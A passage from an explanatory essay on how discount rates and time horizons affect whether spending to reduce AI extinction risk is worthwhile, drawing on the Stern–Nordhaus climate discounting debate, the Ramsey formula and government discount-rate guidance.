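The first 2,000 years contribute 264 of the 265, so the result does not depend on a small chance of an enormous future. An even shorter horizon is enough if it also counts the living, whom Kosonen leaves out. About 8.3 billion of the 25 billion lives are already here, and about 120 years of births supply the rest. If only the living count, the donor's break-even probability is about 0.3%, and a gift to AI safety beats the bednets when the risk is higher than that. With 25 billion lives at stake, M is about 3 and the threshold falls to Kosonen's 0.1%.

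The weak point is the claim that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk. Kosonen takes it from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who think it plausible, but no measurement supports it. In the running example, Americans alone spend about $2.1 trillion over ten years to remove 10% of the risk, which is over 200 times as much for each percent. If $1 billion removed only 0.1% of the risk, humanity would need an expected lifespan of about 1,900 years for the donation to be the better choice, so a horizon of two or three centuries would no longer be enough.

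Kosonen's other examples show how much the effectiveness of the work matters. Preventing pandemics beats bednets only if humanity can expect to last about 900,000 years, and detecting asteroids does so only if it can expect to last 600 million years. If these estimates are right, a donor who stops counting after three centuries could therefore prefer AI safety to bednets and bednets to asteroid detection.

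Some people would object that a 1 in 10 billion chance of making a difference is too small to act on. In her thesis and a later working paper, *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023), Kosonen replies that donors should consider what they can achieve together, since otherwise each might ignore a danger they could jointly prevent. A commenter on *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* doubts that a utilitarian can make this argument, because a single donor does not control what the others do. The dispute matters less for a government, which can spend the whole billion itself.

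### Two people on either side of the line

The obvious objection to any cut-off is that it treats nearly identical people completely differently, when no difference between them could justify this. Suppose the rule counts the whole life of everyone born in the next hundred years. It would count all 80 years of the life of a baby born on the last day, but none of the life of a baby born in the same hospital the next morning.

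A defender can answer that concern and knowledge both fade gradually with distance in time, and that a sharp cut-off is a convenient approximation, much as a voting age is. A smoothly falling weight, such as discounting provides, would avoid the jump. The exact date also makes little practical difference. Moving the cut-off from 100 years to 110 changes M from 2.5 to 2.75 and p* from 0.33% to 0.30%, and nobody knows the risk of an AI catastrophe that precisely.

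That argument works when the dispute is over moving the cutoff by a decade. It is less convincing when the choice is between a century and a millennium, because p* then differs by a factor of ten. In that case the defender has to return to the reasons for having a cutoff at all.

The difficulty of predicting the distant future is a weaker reason to ignore later generations when assessing extinction than when assessing most policies. Nobody can say how a school built today will affect people in 2400, but if humanity dies out in the 2030s, we can be sure there will be no people in 2400. We don't know whether humanity would otherwise have lasted that long or whether life would have been good. At Ord's level of risk, continued indefinitely, the chance of reaching 2400 is about one half. That is a reason to halve the weight of that year. Doubts about the quality of life then might justify cutting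 it further, but it is hard to see how they could justify cutting it to zero.

Even the discount for later extinction is easy to set too high. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that a fixed risk of 0.1% a year implies less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years, which seems much too pessimistic. But nobody knows the yearly risk. If it is equally likely to be 0.2% or zero, the average is still 0.1%, but the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about one half.

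Appealing to what people care about supports a declining weight more easily than a cut-off. People who love their grandchildren usually want them to have full lives, which for many will include grandchildren of their own. Concern passed along this way weakens with each generation but has no natural end point. Even if most people's concern does stop after a century, that may be poor evidence about what matters. A comment in *Is the Far Future Irrelevant for Moral Decision-Making?* raises the concern that similar arguments would have counted just as well against caring about people in other countries.

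Someone who defends a short horizon as public policy can accept most of this. Citizens' willingness to pay is a reasonable basis for a public budget, even if it is a poor guide to ethics. A short horizon is therefore easier to defend as a rule for governments than as a claim about whose lives matter.

### A horizon that moves

A hundred-year horizon ends in 2126 for a decision made in 2026, but in 2136 for one made in 2036. This can make plans inconsistent. Suppose a disaster is due in 2130, and a safeguard against it costs $1 billion in 2026 or $5 billion in 2035. In 2026 the disaster is beyond the horizon, so preventing it counts for nothing. By 2035 the horizon will have moved to 2135, so the years of life lost between 2130 and 2135 will count, and $5 billion may look like a bargain. A planner who foresees this might buy the safeguard in 2026, purely to save her successor the extra $4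 billion, or she might try to stop her successor from buying it at all. Neither is a sensible way to treat the people of 2130, because their interests are the same whichever year the decision is made.

Fixing the date would remove the inconsistency but create a worse problem. If nothing after 2126 ever counts, then in 2120 only the next six years of anyone's life matter, even for people already born. Counting "the living, their children and their grandchildren" doesn't remove the inconsistency, because that group also changes as people are born. Discounting at a constant yearly rate avoids it, because the relative weight of any two future years never changes.

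How much this inconsistency matters depends on when the danger arrives. For a catastrophe in ten years, a horizon fixed at 2126 leaves 90 years of life to count afterward, and one that moves forward each year leaves 100. M is about 2.9 and p* about 0.28% with the fixed horizon, compared with about 3.3 and 0.25% with the moving one. The difference would hardly affect a planner deciding whether to act against AI risk this decade. The inconsistency matters much more for dangers near the edge of the horizon, such as slow climate change or stored waste that will start to leak in a hundred years.

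## The Stern–Nordhaus dispute over discounting climate damage

A constant yearly discount rate avoids the problems of a cut-off, but someone still has to choose the rate. Economists have argued about that choice most fiercely over climate change, where the costs of action come early and most of the benefits come after 2100. The dispute intensified in October 2006, when the British government published the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change. Its lead author, the economist Nicholas Stern, recommended spending about 1% of world GDP a year on strong action, starting immediately. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had worked on the problem for three decades, favoured modest emissions cuts at first and deeper ones later. Both expected people to be much richer in a hundred years, even with little action on the climate. They disagreed mainly about how much less to count losses that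 fall on those later, richer people.

### The Ramsey formula

Both men used a framework from a 1928 paper on saving by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher. In it, the consumption discount rate is

r = δ + ηg.

Here δ is the pure rate of time preference, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. If η = 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if η = 2, it does a quarter as much.

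If δ is 1%, η is 2 and consumption grows by 1.5% a year, then r is 4%, and an extra $100 next year is worth about $96 today. One percentage point of r comes from giving people less weight because they live later, and the other three come from expecting them to be richer. Someone who weights every generation equally would set δ to zero but still discount money at 3%.

The second part of the formula can also turn negative. In *Discounting Climate Change*, the economist Partha Dasgupta (2008) gives a case where consumption falls by 1% a year, δ is zero and η is 2. The discount rate is then −2%, because later people are poorer and an extra dollar helps them more. Several countries in sub-Saharan Africa did get poorer between 1970 and 2000.

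### Stern's case

Stern held that policy should treat all generations equally, so a government should not count hardship in 2150 as less bad than the same hardship now just because its victims are not yet born. The only reason he accepted for a positive δ was that humanity might die out before the benefits reached anyone. He allowed 0.1% a year for that, which amounts to a chance of almost 10% that humanity ends within a century.

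Stern set η to 1 and expected consumption per person to grow by about 1.3% a year, which makes r 1.4%. When η is 1, losing 1% of income is equally bad for a rich person and a poor one, so economic growth doesn't affect how percentage losses at different dates compare. Climate damage of 5% of GDP a century from now counts about nine-tenths as much as losing 5% of GDP today, however rich people have become.

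### Nordhaus's case

Nordhaus argues that money spent on cutting emissions could go into factories, schools or medical research instead, so the discount rate should be consistent with the returns on those investments and with how much people actually save. With continuous compounding, $1,000 in ordinary investments returning 5.5% a year grows to about $245,000 in a century. The same $1,000 in a climate project returning 1.4% a year avoids about $4,000 of damage. A government that chose the climate project out of fairness to its descendants would leave them poorer than if it had made the ordinary investments.

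The gradual approach is therefore to build up physical capital and skills now, especially in poor countries, and divert more to the climate once people are richer. Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, argued that Stern's call for drastic early action depended decisively on combining a near-zero δ with a particular value of η. He thought Stern's conclusion would not hold under assumptions that fit market interest rates and saving.

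In his work of the 1990s, Nordhaus used a δ that started at 3% a year and an η of 1. By the time of the 2007 review, he was using a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2. With Stern's growth rate of 1.3%, the older pair gives r = 4.3% and the newer pair 4.1%, so halving δ while doubling η barely changed how he discounted money. Market returns can at best determine r, and many combinations of δ and η produce the same r. The combination matters when counting future lives, because a δ of 0.1% gave a break-even probability of 0.032% in the running example, and a δ of 1.5% gave one about ten times as high.

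### A harm one century away

Another of Stern's many critics, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2007), guessed in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* that most economists would accept a "trio of twos": 2% for δ, 2 for η and 2% for growth. The table compares the present value of $1,000 of harm a hundred years from now under these assumptions.

| Assumptions | δ | η | g | r | Value today |
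|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $247 |
| Nordhaus in the 1990s | 3% | 1 | 1.3% | 4.3% | $14 |
| Nordhaus in 2007 | 1.5% | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | $17 |
| Nordhaus in 2007, with faster growth | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4 |
| Weitzman's typical critic | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | $2.50 |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of a hundred. Weitzman notes that two economists who agreed about discounting would have to disagree a hundredfold about the damage to be as far apart.

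He also tests how this affects policy by supposing that the world can give up 1% of GDP now to prevent the loss of 5% of GDP a century from now. The benefit is 4.5 times the cost with Stern's parameters, about a tenth of the cost with the trio of twos, and about 0.3 times the cost with Nordhaus's 2007 parameters and Stern's growth rate. The policy clearly fails in the last two cases.

The pattern is similar for carbon prices. Dasgupta (2006), in *Accounting for well-being*, compares estimates of the damage done by one more ton of carbon emitted today. (Dividing by about 3.7 gives the damage per ton of carbon dioxide.) In DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, the damage was about $13 with his older parameters, while Stern's central figure was about $310. Using Stern's δ in DICE raises the estimate to about $150. Both men then used η = 1, so δ alone accounts for a factor of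 almost 12, and all other differences, including those in climate science, account for a factor of about 2. Also assuming a more pessimistic worst case in DICE raises the estimate to $400, above Stern's.

Tol and Yohe (2006) called the Review's low discount rate debatable, but they considered two other parts of its analysis substandard. In their view, Stern had counted risk twice and had assumed that societies would stay equally vulnerable to the climate for two centuries or more.

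### Can markets settle the rate?

The market-based approach lets economists discount the future without substituting their own values for everybody else's, an advantage its critics tend to overlook. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, describe how this works in an ideal market. Patient people lend and impatient people borrow until, at the going interest rate, nobody gains from lending or borrowing another dollar. They may disagree completely about how much the future matters, but at the margin they all trade present for future consumption on the same terms, which an economist can then use. Weitzman makes this point against Stern, arguing that Stern should at least have tried to infer δ from the way people behave.

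But people who are not yet born do none of this lending or borrowing, so the market rate reflects what the living want, including whatever they want for their descendants. The dispute is about whether that is enough. Millner and Heal count the absence of future people among several reasons to doubt that even perfect markets would reveal the right rate. Dasgupta adds that people do much of their saving to spread consumption over their own lives, which is a different decision from how much to leave to their children, so their impatience in the first need not apply to the second.

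Private returns also leave out the damage that investments do to the climate. Dasgupta thinks the true return to society on energy-intensive investments may be negative, even though investors profit from them. This is a problem for Nordhaus because he uses market returns to discount climate damage, where this omission makes them least reliable.

Economists also disagree about which rate of return to use. Weitzman puts the historical return on US Treasury bills at about 1% a year after inflation and the return on shares at about 7%. At 1%, $1,000 of harm in a century is worth $368 today, and at 7% it is worth 91 cents. William Cline, an economist who had reached conclusions much like Stern's in 1992, defended a rate of 1.5% partly by pointing to Treasury bills. Nordhaus replied that the rate on safe assets was the wrong one to use. The usual reason is that the benefits of public projects tend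 to rise and fall with the economy, as profits do. Weitzman is less sure that this holds for the climate. Much of the damage would fall on farming, coasts and natural landscapes, which may depend little on progress in computing or medicine. If the link to the wider economy were half as strong as Nordhaus's model implies, the appropriate rate over a century would be 1.7%, close to Stern's.

Weitzman also worked backwards from the returns on bills and shares to the values of δ and η that would explain both, and got a δ of 151% a year and an η of 150. These values are far too high to use. Consumption has been so steady that only extreme risk aversion could explain the gap between the two returns. Stern's parameters conflict with how people save and invest, but it is hard to make the standard model match that behaviour with any sensible parameters.

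The opportunity-cost argument holds up better, though it doesn't require a high discount rate. A government can discount at a low, ethically chosen rate and still count each dollar diverted from productive investment as costing more than a dollar. Dasgupta describes this 1960s technique and notes that Cline was the only one of the climate economists to mention it. Using it requires knowing what the climate spending would displace. If people would otherwise have spent the money on holidays, no high-yielding investment is lost. Even if they would have put it into shares, the $245,000 reaches the people of the next century only if every generation in between leaves it invested.

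### Weitzman on uncertainty and catastrophe

Weitzman found Stern's parameters unconvincing, but he also thought economists knew much less about the right rate than they usually admit, and that this ignorance is a reason to use a lower one. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 6% or 1.4%. The $1,000 of harm is then worth either $2.50 or $247 today. The average of those values is about $125, which corresponds to a rate of roughly 2%, whereas discounting at the average rate of 3.7% would give only about $25. Over long periods the lower rate largely determines the average value, because the higher one reduces distant harms to almost nothing. Given this and the doubts about market returns, he thought a rate of perhaps 2% to 4% was reasonable, with a degree of urgency between Stern's and that of his critics.

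Weitzman was mainly interested in disasters. Using the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, he put the chance of more than 6°C of further warming within a century at very roughly 3%. The Earth has not been that hot for tens of millions of years. He proposed treating climate spending as insurance against such an outcome, whereas most of the debate had been about how to share consumption between a fairly comfortable present and a much richer future.

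In the Ramsey framework with a constant η, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as people approach destitution. Weitzman assumed that people have only a limited record from which to estimate how fast and how steadily consumption will grow. The probability of near-destitution then shrinks too slowly to offset the rising value of consumption, so the expected value of one guaranteed extra unit in the future is infinite. Taken literally, this would justify almost any sacrifice now. Weitzman treated it as a warning about analyses that concentrate on likely outcomes, and considered its importance in any particular case a matter of judgment. Dasgupta found a related problem even when extreme outcomes are less likely than Weitzman supposed, which is that there may be no best policy. He considered several repairs and thought none of them entirely satisfactory.

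Weitzman's practical advice was closer to Nordhaus's than to Stern's. He wanted governments to steadily deepen carbon cuts, spend serious money on detecting early signs of a runaway climate, and prepare emergency measures. They could still "declare all-out war" on emissions in ten or twenty years if that then looked best. He allowed that Stern might turn out to be right for the wrong reasons. But waiting for early warnings is a poor plan if they come too late to act on, and Weitzman accepted that nobody had yet ruled out that possibility.

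### Dasgupta on the other parameter

Dasgupta accepted a δ of 0.1% but objected to Stern's η, which he thought showed too little concern about inequality between rich and poor people. If later generations will be much better off, an η of 1 implies that their poorer ancestors should give up a great deal for them.

To show this, he used a model economy in which every investment earns a fixed return r. If people saved in the way that the parameters recommend, the share of output saved each year would be

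(r − δ) / (ηr).

With a return of 4% and Stern's parameters, the implied saving rate is 97.5%. Britain was saving about 15% at the time. The implied rate falls to 49% if η is 2, about 32% if η is 3, and 24% if η is 4. Dasgupta called the 97.5% figure absurd and suggested an η of 2 to 3, or perhaps higher.

The economist Brad DeLong disputed the test in a reply quoted by Econlib, arguing that output in Dasgupta's model is much broader than reported GDP, so the model's saving rate is not comparable with the British figure. He still agreed that η was the important choice, and thought Stern should have tried values from 1 to 5. Stern complained that the model was artificial. Dasgupta agreed, but said that only a simple model lets people see which parameter determines the result.

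The test casts doubt on Stern's combination of δ and η but is less useful for deciding which of the two to change. Nordhaus's values (δ = 1.5%, η = 2) give a saving rate of about 31%, almost the same as Dasgupta's result for an η of 3. Dasgupta prefers to change η because a higher δ penalises people for being born later, whether they are rich or poor. With δ at 2% a year, the welfare of a generation 35 years from now would count only half as much as our own, which he finds hard to justify.

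A high η also has uncomfortable implications. Dasgupta compares a person living on $360 a year with one living on $36,000. If η is 2, a 1% loss for the poor person is as bad as a 50% loss for the rich one, and if η is 3, it is as bad as a 93% loss. Rich countries do not behave as if they believed anything like this, and the economist Thomas Schelling argued that their small aid budgets are hard to reconcile with their professed concern for future victims of warming. Dasgupta replies that rich countries owe those victims something extra because they are causing much of the harm, whereas much of today's poverty has causes, such as bad government, that outsiders can do little about. His reply is reasonable, but it depends on responsibility for harm, which the Ramsey formula does not include.

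In climate policy, a higher η can have the same effect as a higher δ. With growth of 1.3%, a δ of zero and an η of 3 give a discount rate of 3.9%, close to the 4.1% from Nordhaus's 2007 parameters. In Weitzman's test, spending 1% of GDP now prevents a loss of 5% of GDP a century from now. With Stern's δ and growth rate, the spending is justified only if η is below about 2.2. Dasgupta's preferred range includes values on both sides of that threshold. He also stresses that a higher η may strengthen the case for action. It gives more weight to outcomes in which people end up poor, and warming is likely to do the most harm in the tropics, where many people are already poor.

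### Later developments

Stern (2014), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2*, wrote that many discussions of discounting contained serious analytical errors. He blamed them partly on too little attention to the size of the potential damage, and partly on overlooked problems with market information. The first complaint fits with Weitzman's point about disasters. The growth rate g in the Ramsey formula depends partly on the damage from warming. If warming is bad enough to stop growth, g falls and the discount rate r falls with it, so a rate calculated from past growth will be too high in the futures that matter most.

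A decade after the Review, whether an ambitious target was worth its cost still depended on the discount rate. In *Weighing the Costs and Benefits of Climate Change to Our Children*, Dietz, Groom and Pizer (2016) used a version of DICE 2013 to examine a plan that keeps warming below 2°C. The plan's cost reaches nearly 4% of consumption in 2060 and is mostly repaid after 2100, for a return of 2.9% a year. That is below the 4% to 5% discount rate they attributed to Nordhaus and just short of the 3% that the US government had recently used, but about twice what Stern required.

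The same model gives a very different answer when the climate is more sensitive to emissions and damage rises steeply. Living standards then rise for a while but fall back to their present level by the end of 2200. The 2°C plan then passes at 3%, as would much stronger action. Dietz and his co-authors also point out that economists disagree within both the ethical camp and the market camp. Other plausible readings of the evidence could multiply the weight on benefits a century away by up to five. At 3%, that would raise the weight from about one-twentieth to about a quarter, which is what Stern's 1.4% implies.

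Millner and Heal try to reconcile the two approaches by looking for fair ways to combine the views people hold, because they doubt that argument will ever remove all disagreement about values. Several methods exist, and all of them recommend very low discount rates for the distant future. Weitzman's averaging shows one way this can happen. High rates make distant benefits nearly worthless, so views with high rates add almost nothing to the average, and the views with low rates largely determine the result. But the recommendation covers only benefits that are certain to arrive. Someone who agreed with Nordhaus that the benefits of cutting emissions rise and fall with the economy could accept it and still discount those benefits at a higher rate.

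## What carries over from climate damage to human extinction

The dispute between Stern and Nordhaus was mostly about lost income. Much of the discount on that income comes from ηg, the part of the Ramsey formula that reflects rising incomes. The main loss from extinction is lives, and being richer does not make a year of life worth less to the person living it. So η and g have little effect on the calculation for extinction, and the main disagreement is over δ.

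### Why growth cancels

A person gets welfare u(c) from a year of life with consumption c, and u′(c) is the welfare from one extra unit of consumption. As in Ord's *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, u(c) is zero if the person would be indifferent to having the year added to their life. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) gives the value of the year in money. Jones converts the welfare of a remaining lifetime into years of consumption in the same way.

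A year of life lost at time t is therefore worth

u(cₜ) / u′(cₜ)

in the money of that time. Converting this to today's money requires a discount factor. Millner and Heal define it as the value of a little extra consumption later divided by the value of a little extra now, which in the Ramsey framework is

e^(−δt) × u′(cₜ) / u′(c₀) = e^(−(δ + ηg)t).

Multiplying the two expressions removes u′(cₜ) and leaves

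e^(−δt) × u(cₜ) / u′(c₀).

The total loss is the sum of e^(−δt)u(cₜ) over all the years of life that people would have lived, divided by the constant u′(c₀). Richer people would pay more dollars for a year of life because each dollar matters less to them, but the growth part of the discount rate discounts those dollars by the same proportion.

For example, suppose consumption grows 2% a year, doubling from $60,000 now to $120,000 in 35 years, and η is 2. Suppose also that a year of life today is worth five times a year's consumption, or $300,000, which is roughly what Jones's figures imply. Doubling consumption then raises the welfare in a year of life by 10% and cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter of its current level. A year of life 35 years from now is therefore worth $300,000 × 1.1 × 4, or $1.32 million, before discounting. Discounting for growth at 4% a year divides this by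 four, to $330,000, slightly more than the value of a year of life today.

The $330,000 must still be discounted for pure time preference (δ). Stern's rate of 0.1% lowers it to about $319,000, and Nordhaus's 1.5% lowers it to about $196,000. Discounting for growth without first raising the value of life would be a mistake, giving only $75,000 even with δ at zero.

British government guidance reflects the same point. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) told officials to discount effects on health and life at 1.5% a year instead of the standard 3.5%, because extra years of life do not lose value as incomes rise. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, preferred to convert health effects into money first and then discount them like everything else, but noted that the answer is essentially unchanged if the money value of health grows by 2% a year. (The government has since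 lowered the standard rate to 3%, according to the University of York (2026).) Gravelle and Smith (2001), in *Discounting for health effects in cost–benefit and cost‐effectiveness analysis*, had already made the same argument for health economists.

*Does a discount rate measure the costs of climate change* argues that the assumptions behind growth-based discounting do not apply to the most important long-term costs of warming either. Whether such discounting applies therefore depends more on whether the loss is one of income than on whether climate change or AI causes it.

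One objection would restore a little of the growth term. Fleurbaey and Zuber, in *To Discount or Not to Discount?*, think it implausible to weight all years of life equally if welfare is growing. For example, someone who gives priority to the worse off might rather add a year to a hard life now than to a comfortable one later. But the rate they defend for health is very low, and they say it should not depend on market interest rates.

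### Stern's and Nordhaus's rates applied to AI

The table compares what several positions in the climate debate imply for lost income and for extinction. The thresholds are for the running example, with a constant population and growth left out. The last column shows the result of applying the full consumption discount rate to lives without raising their value.

| Assumptions | δ | r | Value today of $1,000 lost in a century | p* | p* using r by mistake |
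|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1.4% | $247 | 0.032% | 0.33% |
| Dasgupta, with η = 3 | 0.1% | 4.0% | $18 | 0.032% | 0.58% |
| Nordhaus in 2007 | 1.5% | 4.1% | $17 | 0.35% | 0.59% |
| Weitzman's typical critic | 2% | 6% | $2.50 | 0.42% | 0.66% |
| Nordhaus in the 1990s | 3% | 4.3% | $14 | 0.52% | 0.60% |

Stern's threshold is about one-eleventh of Nordhaus's 2007 threshold. Dasgupta discounts for wealth but hardly at all for time, so he is almost indistinguishable from Nordhaus on lost income but agrees with Stern on extinction. Using r by mistake hides that agreement, makes Stern's threshold ten times too high, and leaves Stern's and Nordhaus's thresholds less than a factor of two apart.

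Stern's and Nordhaus's weights on a dollar of income lost a century from now differ by a factor of 15, but their weights on a year of life at that time differ by a factor of only about 4. Extinction also removes every later year of life, though, and the further away the year, the more their weights differ. A year of life 500 years from now has a weight of 0.61 with Stern's δ and 0.0006 with Nordhaus's. Ord points out that even with a δ of 1%, damage that starts in 500 years and lasts a billion years is less bad than one year of the same damage today.

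The gap between the two thresholds depends on η as well as δ, because η affects how much welfare rises with income. In the worked example, a century of growth at 1.3% raises the welfare in a year of life by about 26% if η is 1 and about 15% if η is 2. If growth then stopped, the gap would be about twelvefold. If it continued forever, the gap would be about 35-fold, because Stern's parameters give substantial weight to people living thousands of years from now, whose welfare keeps rising under those parameters. Few forecasts of ordinary growth can be trusted that far ahead, but it is clear enough that growth lowers the weight on future income and raises the value of future lives.

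Nordhaus's point about the return on other investments applies only partly to extinction, because nobody would be left to inherit the investments. It still matters for deciding when to spend before the danger arrives, because $1,000 invested at 5.5% becomes about $1,730 in ten years and could then buy more safety work. But the money is useless if the catastrophe comes first, and some research takes years whatever its budget.

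Weitzman's averaging carries over to extinction, with δ in place of r. Someone who thinks Stern's and Nordhaus's values of δ are equally likely to be right would average the two multipliers, about 26 and 2.4, and get a threshold of about 0.06%. This is much closer to the threshold from Stern's δ than to the one from Nordhaus's, for the same reason that low rates dominated the average for climate damage. Weitzman's result about unlimited losses does not carry over in the same way, because extinction leaves no survivors, and the result depended on survivors so poor that an extra unit of consumption would be worth almost anything to them.

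### The wait before the catastrophe and the years after it

The discount rate matters so much in climate policy because the benefits come long after the spending. AI catastrophe may be much closer, only ten years away in Jones's baseline. The discount rate then applies over both the wait until the catastrophe and the years of life lost afterwards.

The delay before a catastrophe matters little. Stern's δ reduces the value of the lives at stake by 1% over ten years and only 2% over twenty, while Nordhaus's reduces it by 14% and only 26%. For someone who counts only people alive now, replacing Jones's 1% discount rate gives a break-even probability of 0.75% with Stern's δ and 0.87% with Nordhaus's.

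Almost all of the difference between the Stern and Nordhaus thresholds comes from how their discount rates value the future lost after the catastrophe. Measured from the day of the catastrophe, whenever it happens, that future is worth 1,000 years per person at Stern's rate and 67 at Nordhaus's. Adjusting the multipliers for the ten-year wait lowers the threshold from 0.032% to 0.025% at Stern's rate and from 0.35% to 0.28% at Nordhaus's, so the ratio between them hardly changes.

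How much a person discounts their own next ten years is partly a fact about that person, but how much a government should discount people not yet born is an ethical question, and the two rates can differ. If people now alive discounted the wait at 3% a year and the government discounted everyone born later at 0.1%, the threshold would be less than 1% higher than with 0.1% throughout. Evidence that people are impatient about their own lives therefore matters little to the result unless it also shows how they want to treat later generations.

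The full consumption discount rate still applies to the cost of the effort, because that cost is money. Discounting the ten yearly payments at Nordhaus's 4.1% lowers C, and therefore the threshold, by about 18%, which is small compared with the elevenfold gap.

### Using a risk of extinction to value preventing extinction

Stern's 0.1% reflects only the chance that humanity dies out before the benefits arrive. That works for a dam or a carbon tax, because analysts can treat the chance of extinction as fixed, but it is awkward for a policy meant to change that chance.

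Suppose humanity's only extinction risk is a constant 0.1% a year, so it can expect to last about 1,000 years. Cutting that risk by a tenth for the next ten years adds roughly one year. Making the cut permanent adds 111 years, for an expected future of 1,111. An analyst who kept discounting at 0.1% in both cases would miss most of the second benefit, because the permanent cut lowers the discount rate to 0.09%.

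Using the same 0.1% may also count AI risk twice. It implies about a 1% chance of extinction each decade. Someone who thinks AI alone has a 5% chance of killing everyone in the next ten years cannot also believe that the total risk over those years is 1%. If part of the 0.1% represents AI risk, p already includes that part, and using it again to reduce the value of the future understates what prevention would save.

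The solution is to put the risk that the effort reduces in p, and only the risks that would remain afterwards in the discount. Jones, for example, suggests that existential risks other than AI enter through the discount factor. In general, according to Ord, a later pattern of survival can act as a fixed set of weights as long as the choice under consideration doesn't change it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) deals with a harder case, in which pausing science for a year would also avoid that year's danger. Its model includes the danger in the probability of reaching the later, safer period, so a policy that lowers the danger makes reaching that period more likely.

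Once the risks are separated, Stern's 0.032% threshold comes entirely from a forecast about dangers after the AI risk has passed. His ethical view that later generations count equally gives no finite multiplier on its own. If the later danger were 0.01% a year, the threshold would be 0.0033%, and at 0.2% a year it would be 0.063%. If the same two risks were added to Nordhaus's 1.5%, his threshold would vary only from 0.35% to 0.38%.

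The 1.5% discount rate for health in the British guidance included 1% for "catastrophic risk". If all of that were a yearly chance of extinction, humanity would have about a 63% chance of dying out within a century, and the Treasury surely did not mean that. Freeman and Groom say that the 1% combines existential risk, individual mortality and projects becoming obsolete, "each in unspecified quantities", and they recommend treating these separately. An analyst who took the whole 1% as the risk of extinction would badly undervalue prevention.

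### The Paradox of Doom

Growiec and Prettner argue that people who come to believe in a high risk of extinction will discount the future more heavily, and so be less willing to invest in preventing extinction.

In each period of their model, which can be a year, humanity faces a risk x of extinction (which they write as M), and if it survives, each person faces a separate risk m of dying at any age. The model leaves out every other reason for discounting. A purely selfish person discounts at roughly m + x, because either risk could end their life. Someone who cares equally about all their descendants in a constant population discounts only at x, because extinction would end their family line however many children they had.

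Suppose m is 1.25% a year, which gives an average life of 80 years, and people revise their estimate of x from 0.1% to 0.6%. The selfish person's discount rate rises from about 1.35% to 1.85%, while the rate for someone who cares about their descendants rises sixfold, from 0.1% to 0.6%. In the running example, if the full 0.6% risk remained after the AI risk had passed, the multiplier would fall from 25.7 to 4.9 and p* would rise from 0.032% to 0.17%. Concern for descendants makes people more patient, but a higher estimate of extinction risk then raises their discount rate by a larger proportion.

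The impatience comes from not knowing when extinction will come. Growiec and Prettner find that if people knew the date, however near, the risk would add nothing to their discount rate. A known date acts like a finite horizon, because people would weight the years before it as they otherwise would and expect nothing after it.

Growiec and Prettner offer this as one reason governments neglect catastrophic risks, but it doesn't explain present behaviour very convincingly. They cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted at about 33% a year, and they put the usual rate in macroeconomic models at around 5%. An extra half a percentage point would add little to either. They also say that politicians currently act as if the risk of extinction were close to zero. If so, that risk can't be what makes them impatient. The mechanism could matter more if people came to accept the danger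 and concluded that nothing would reduce it.

Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, for an intervention that people believe will lower the risk. Every mitigation effort worth considering here is meant to do that, so the exception covers all of them. Their argument applies more naturally to investments such as a railway or a pension fund, which pay off only if humanity survives and do nothing to help it survive. A higher risk of extinction is a good reason to invest less in them.

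Even for mitigation, the effect of a greater danger depends on how long the danger and the reduction in it last. For someone with a δ of 1%, the next table gives the gain from removing a tenth of the yearly risk, in discounted years of life per person.

| Yearly extinction risk | Cut lasts forever | Cut lasts ten years, danger continues | Cut lasts ten years, danger then ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
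| 1% | 2.6 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 0.64 | 3.0 |

As the risk increases, the gain rises steeply in the last column and more slowly in the middle one. The paradox appears only in the first column, between risks of 1% and 5%.

For a small permanent cut that removes a fraction f of the risk, the gain is approximately

f × x / (δ + x)².

The value of a permanent cut in the risk is largest when x equals δ. Greater danger strengthens the case for prevention up to that point and weakens it beyond. With Nordhaus's δ of 1.5%, that reversal happens only if humanity faces a permanent risk above 1.5% a year, or about a 78% chance of extinction per century. For someone who shares Stern's view that time alone is no reason to discount, δ is zero, and every increase in the risk makes a permanent cut less valuable.

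## Using governments' official discount rates

A government could decide what to spend on AI risk without settling the dispute over δ by using the discount rate it already applies to roads, hospitals and pollution rules. Official social discount rates are easy to look up, but they are rates for discounting money, so it is easy to misapply them to extinction.

### The case for a standard rate

Using one rate everywhere stops a government from paying more for the same benefit in one department than in another. Suppose a transport ministry discounts at 3% and an AI safety agency at 1%. The agency would pay about 1.8 times as much as the ministry to prevent one death thirty years from now, and moving money from the agency to the ministry would save more lives. Freeman and Groom, who reviewed the British rate in 2026, recommended that public bodies have their own rates only where the timing or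 riskiness of a project's benefits differs.

A common rate is also harder to adjust in favour of a particular project. After the British government announced a lower rate on 7 September 2026, a Conservative MP asked how this affected the cost of a 99-year agreement with Mauritius over the Chagos Islands. According to UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), the minister replied that the payments were still worth £101 million a year in today's money, and that the new rate applied to all long-term government investments of that nature. Payments of £101 million a year for 99 years have a present value of about £2.8 billion at 3.5% and £3.2 billion at 3%. The lower rate increased the present value of distant payments as well as distant benefits from hospitals, and ministers had to accept both effects.

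Official methods also have some legal force. American presidents since Reagan have required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, and courts have struck down rules when agencies paid too little attention to the results. In Britain, departments proposing significant public spending must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), last updated in October 2026. Asking a government to apply its usual test to AI is a much smaller request than asking it to adopt a new moral theory.

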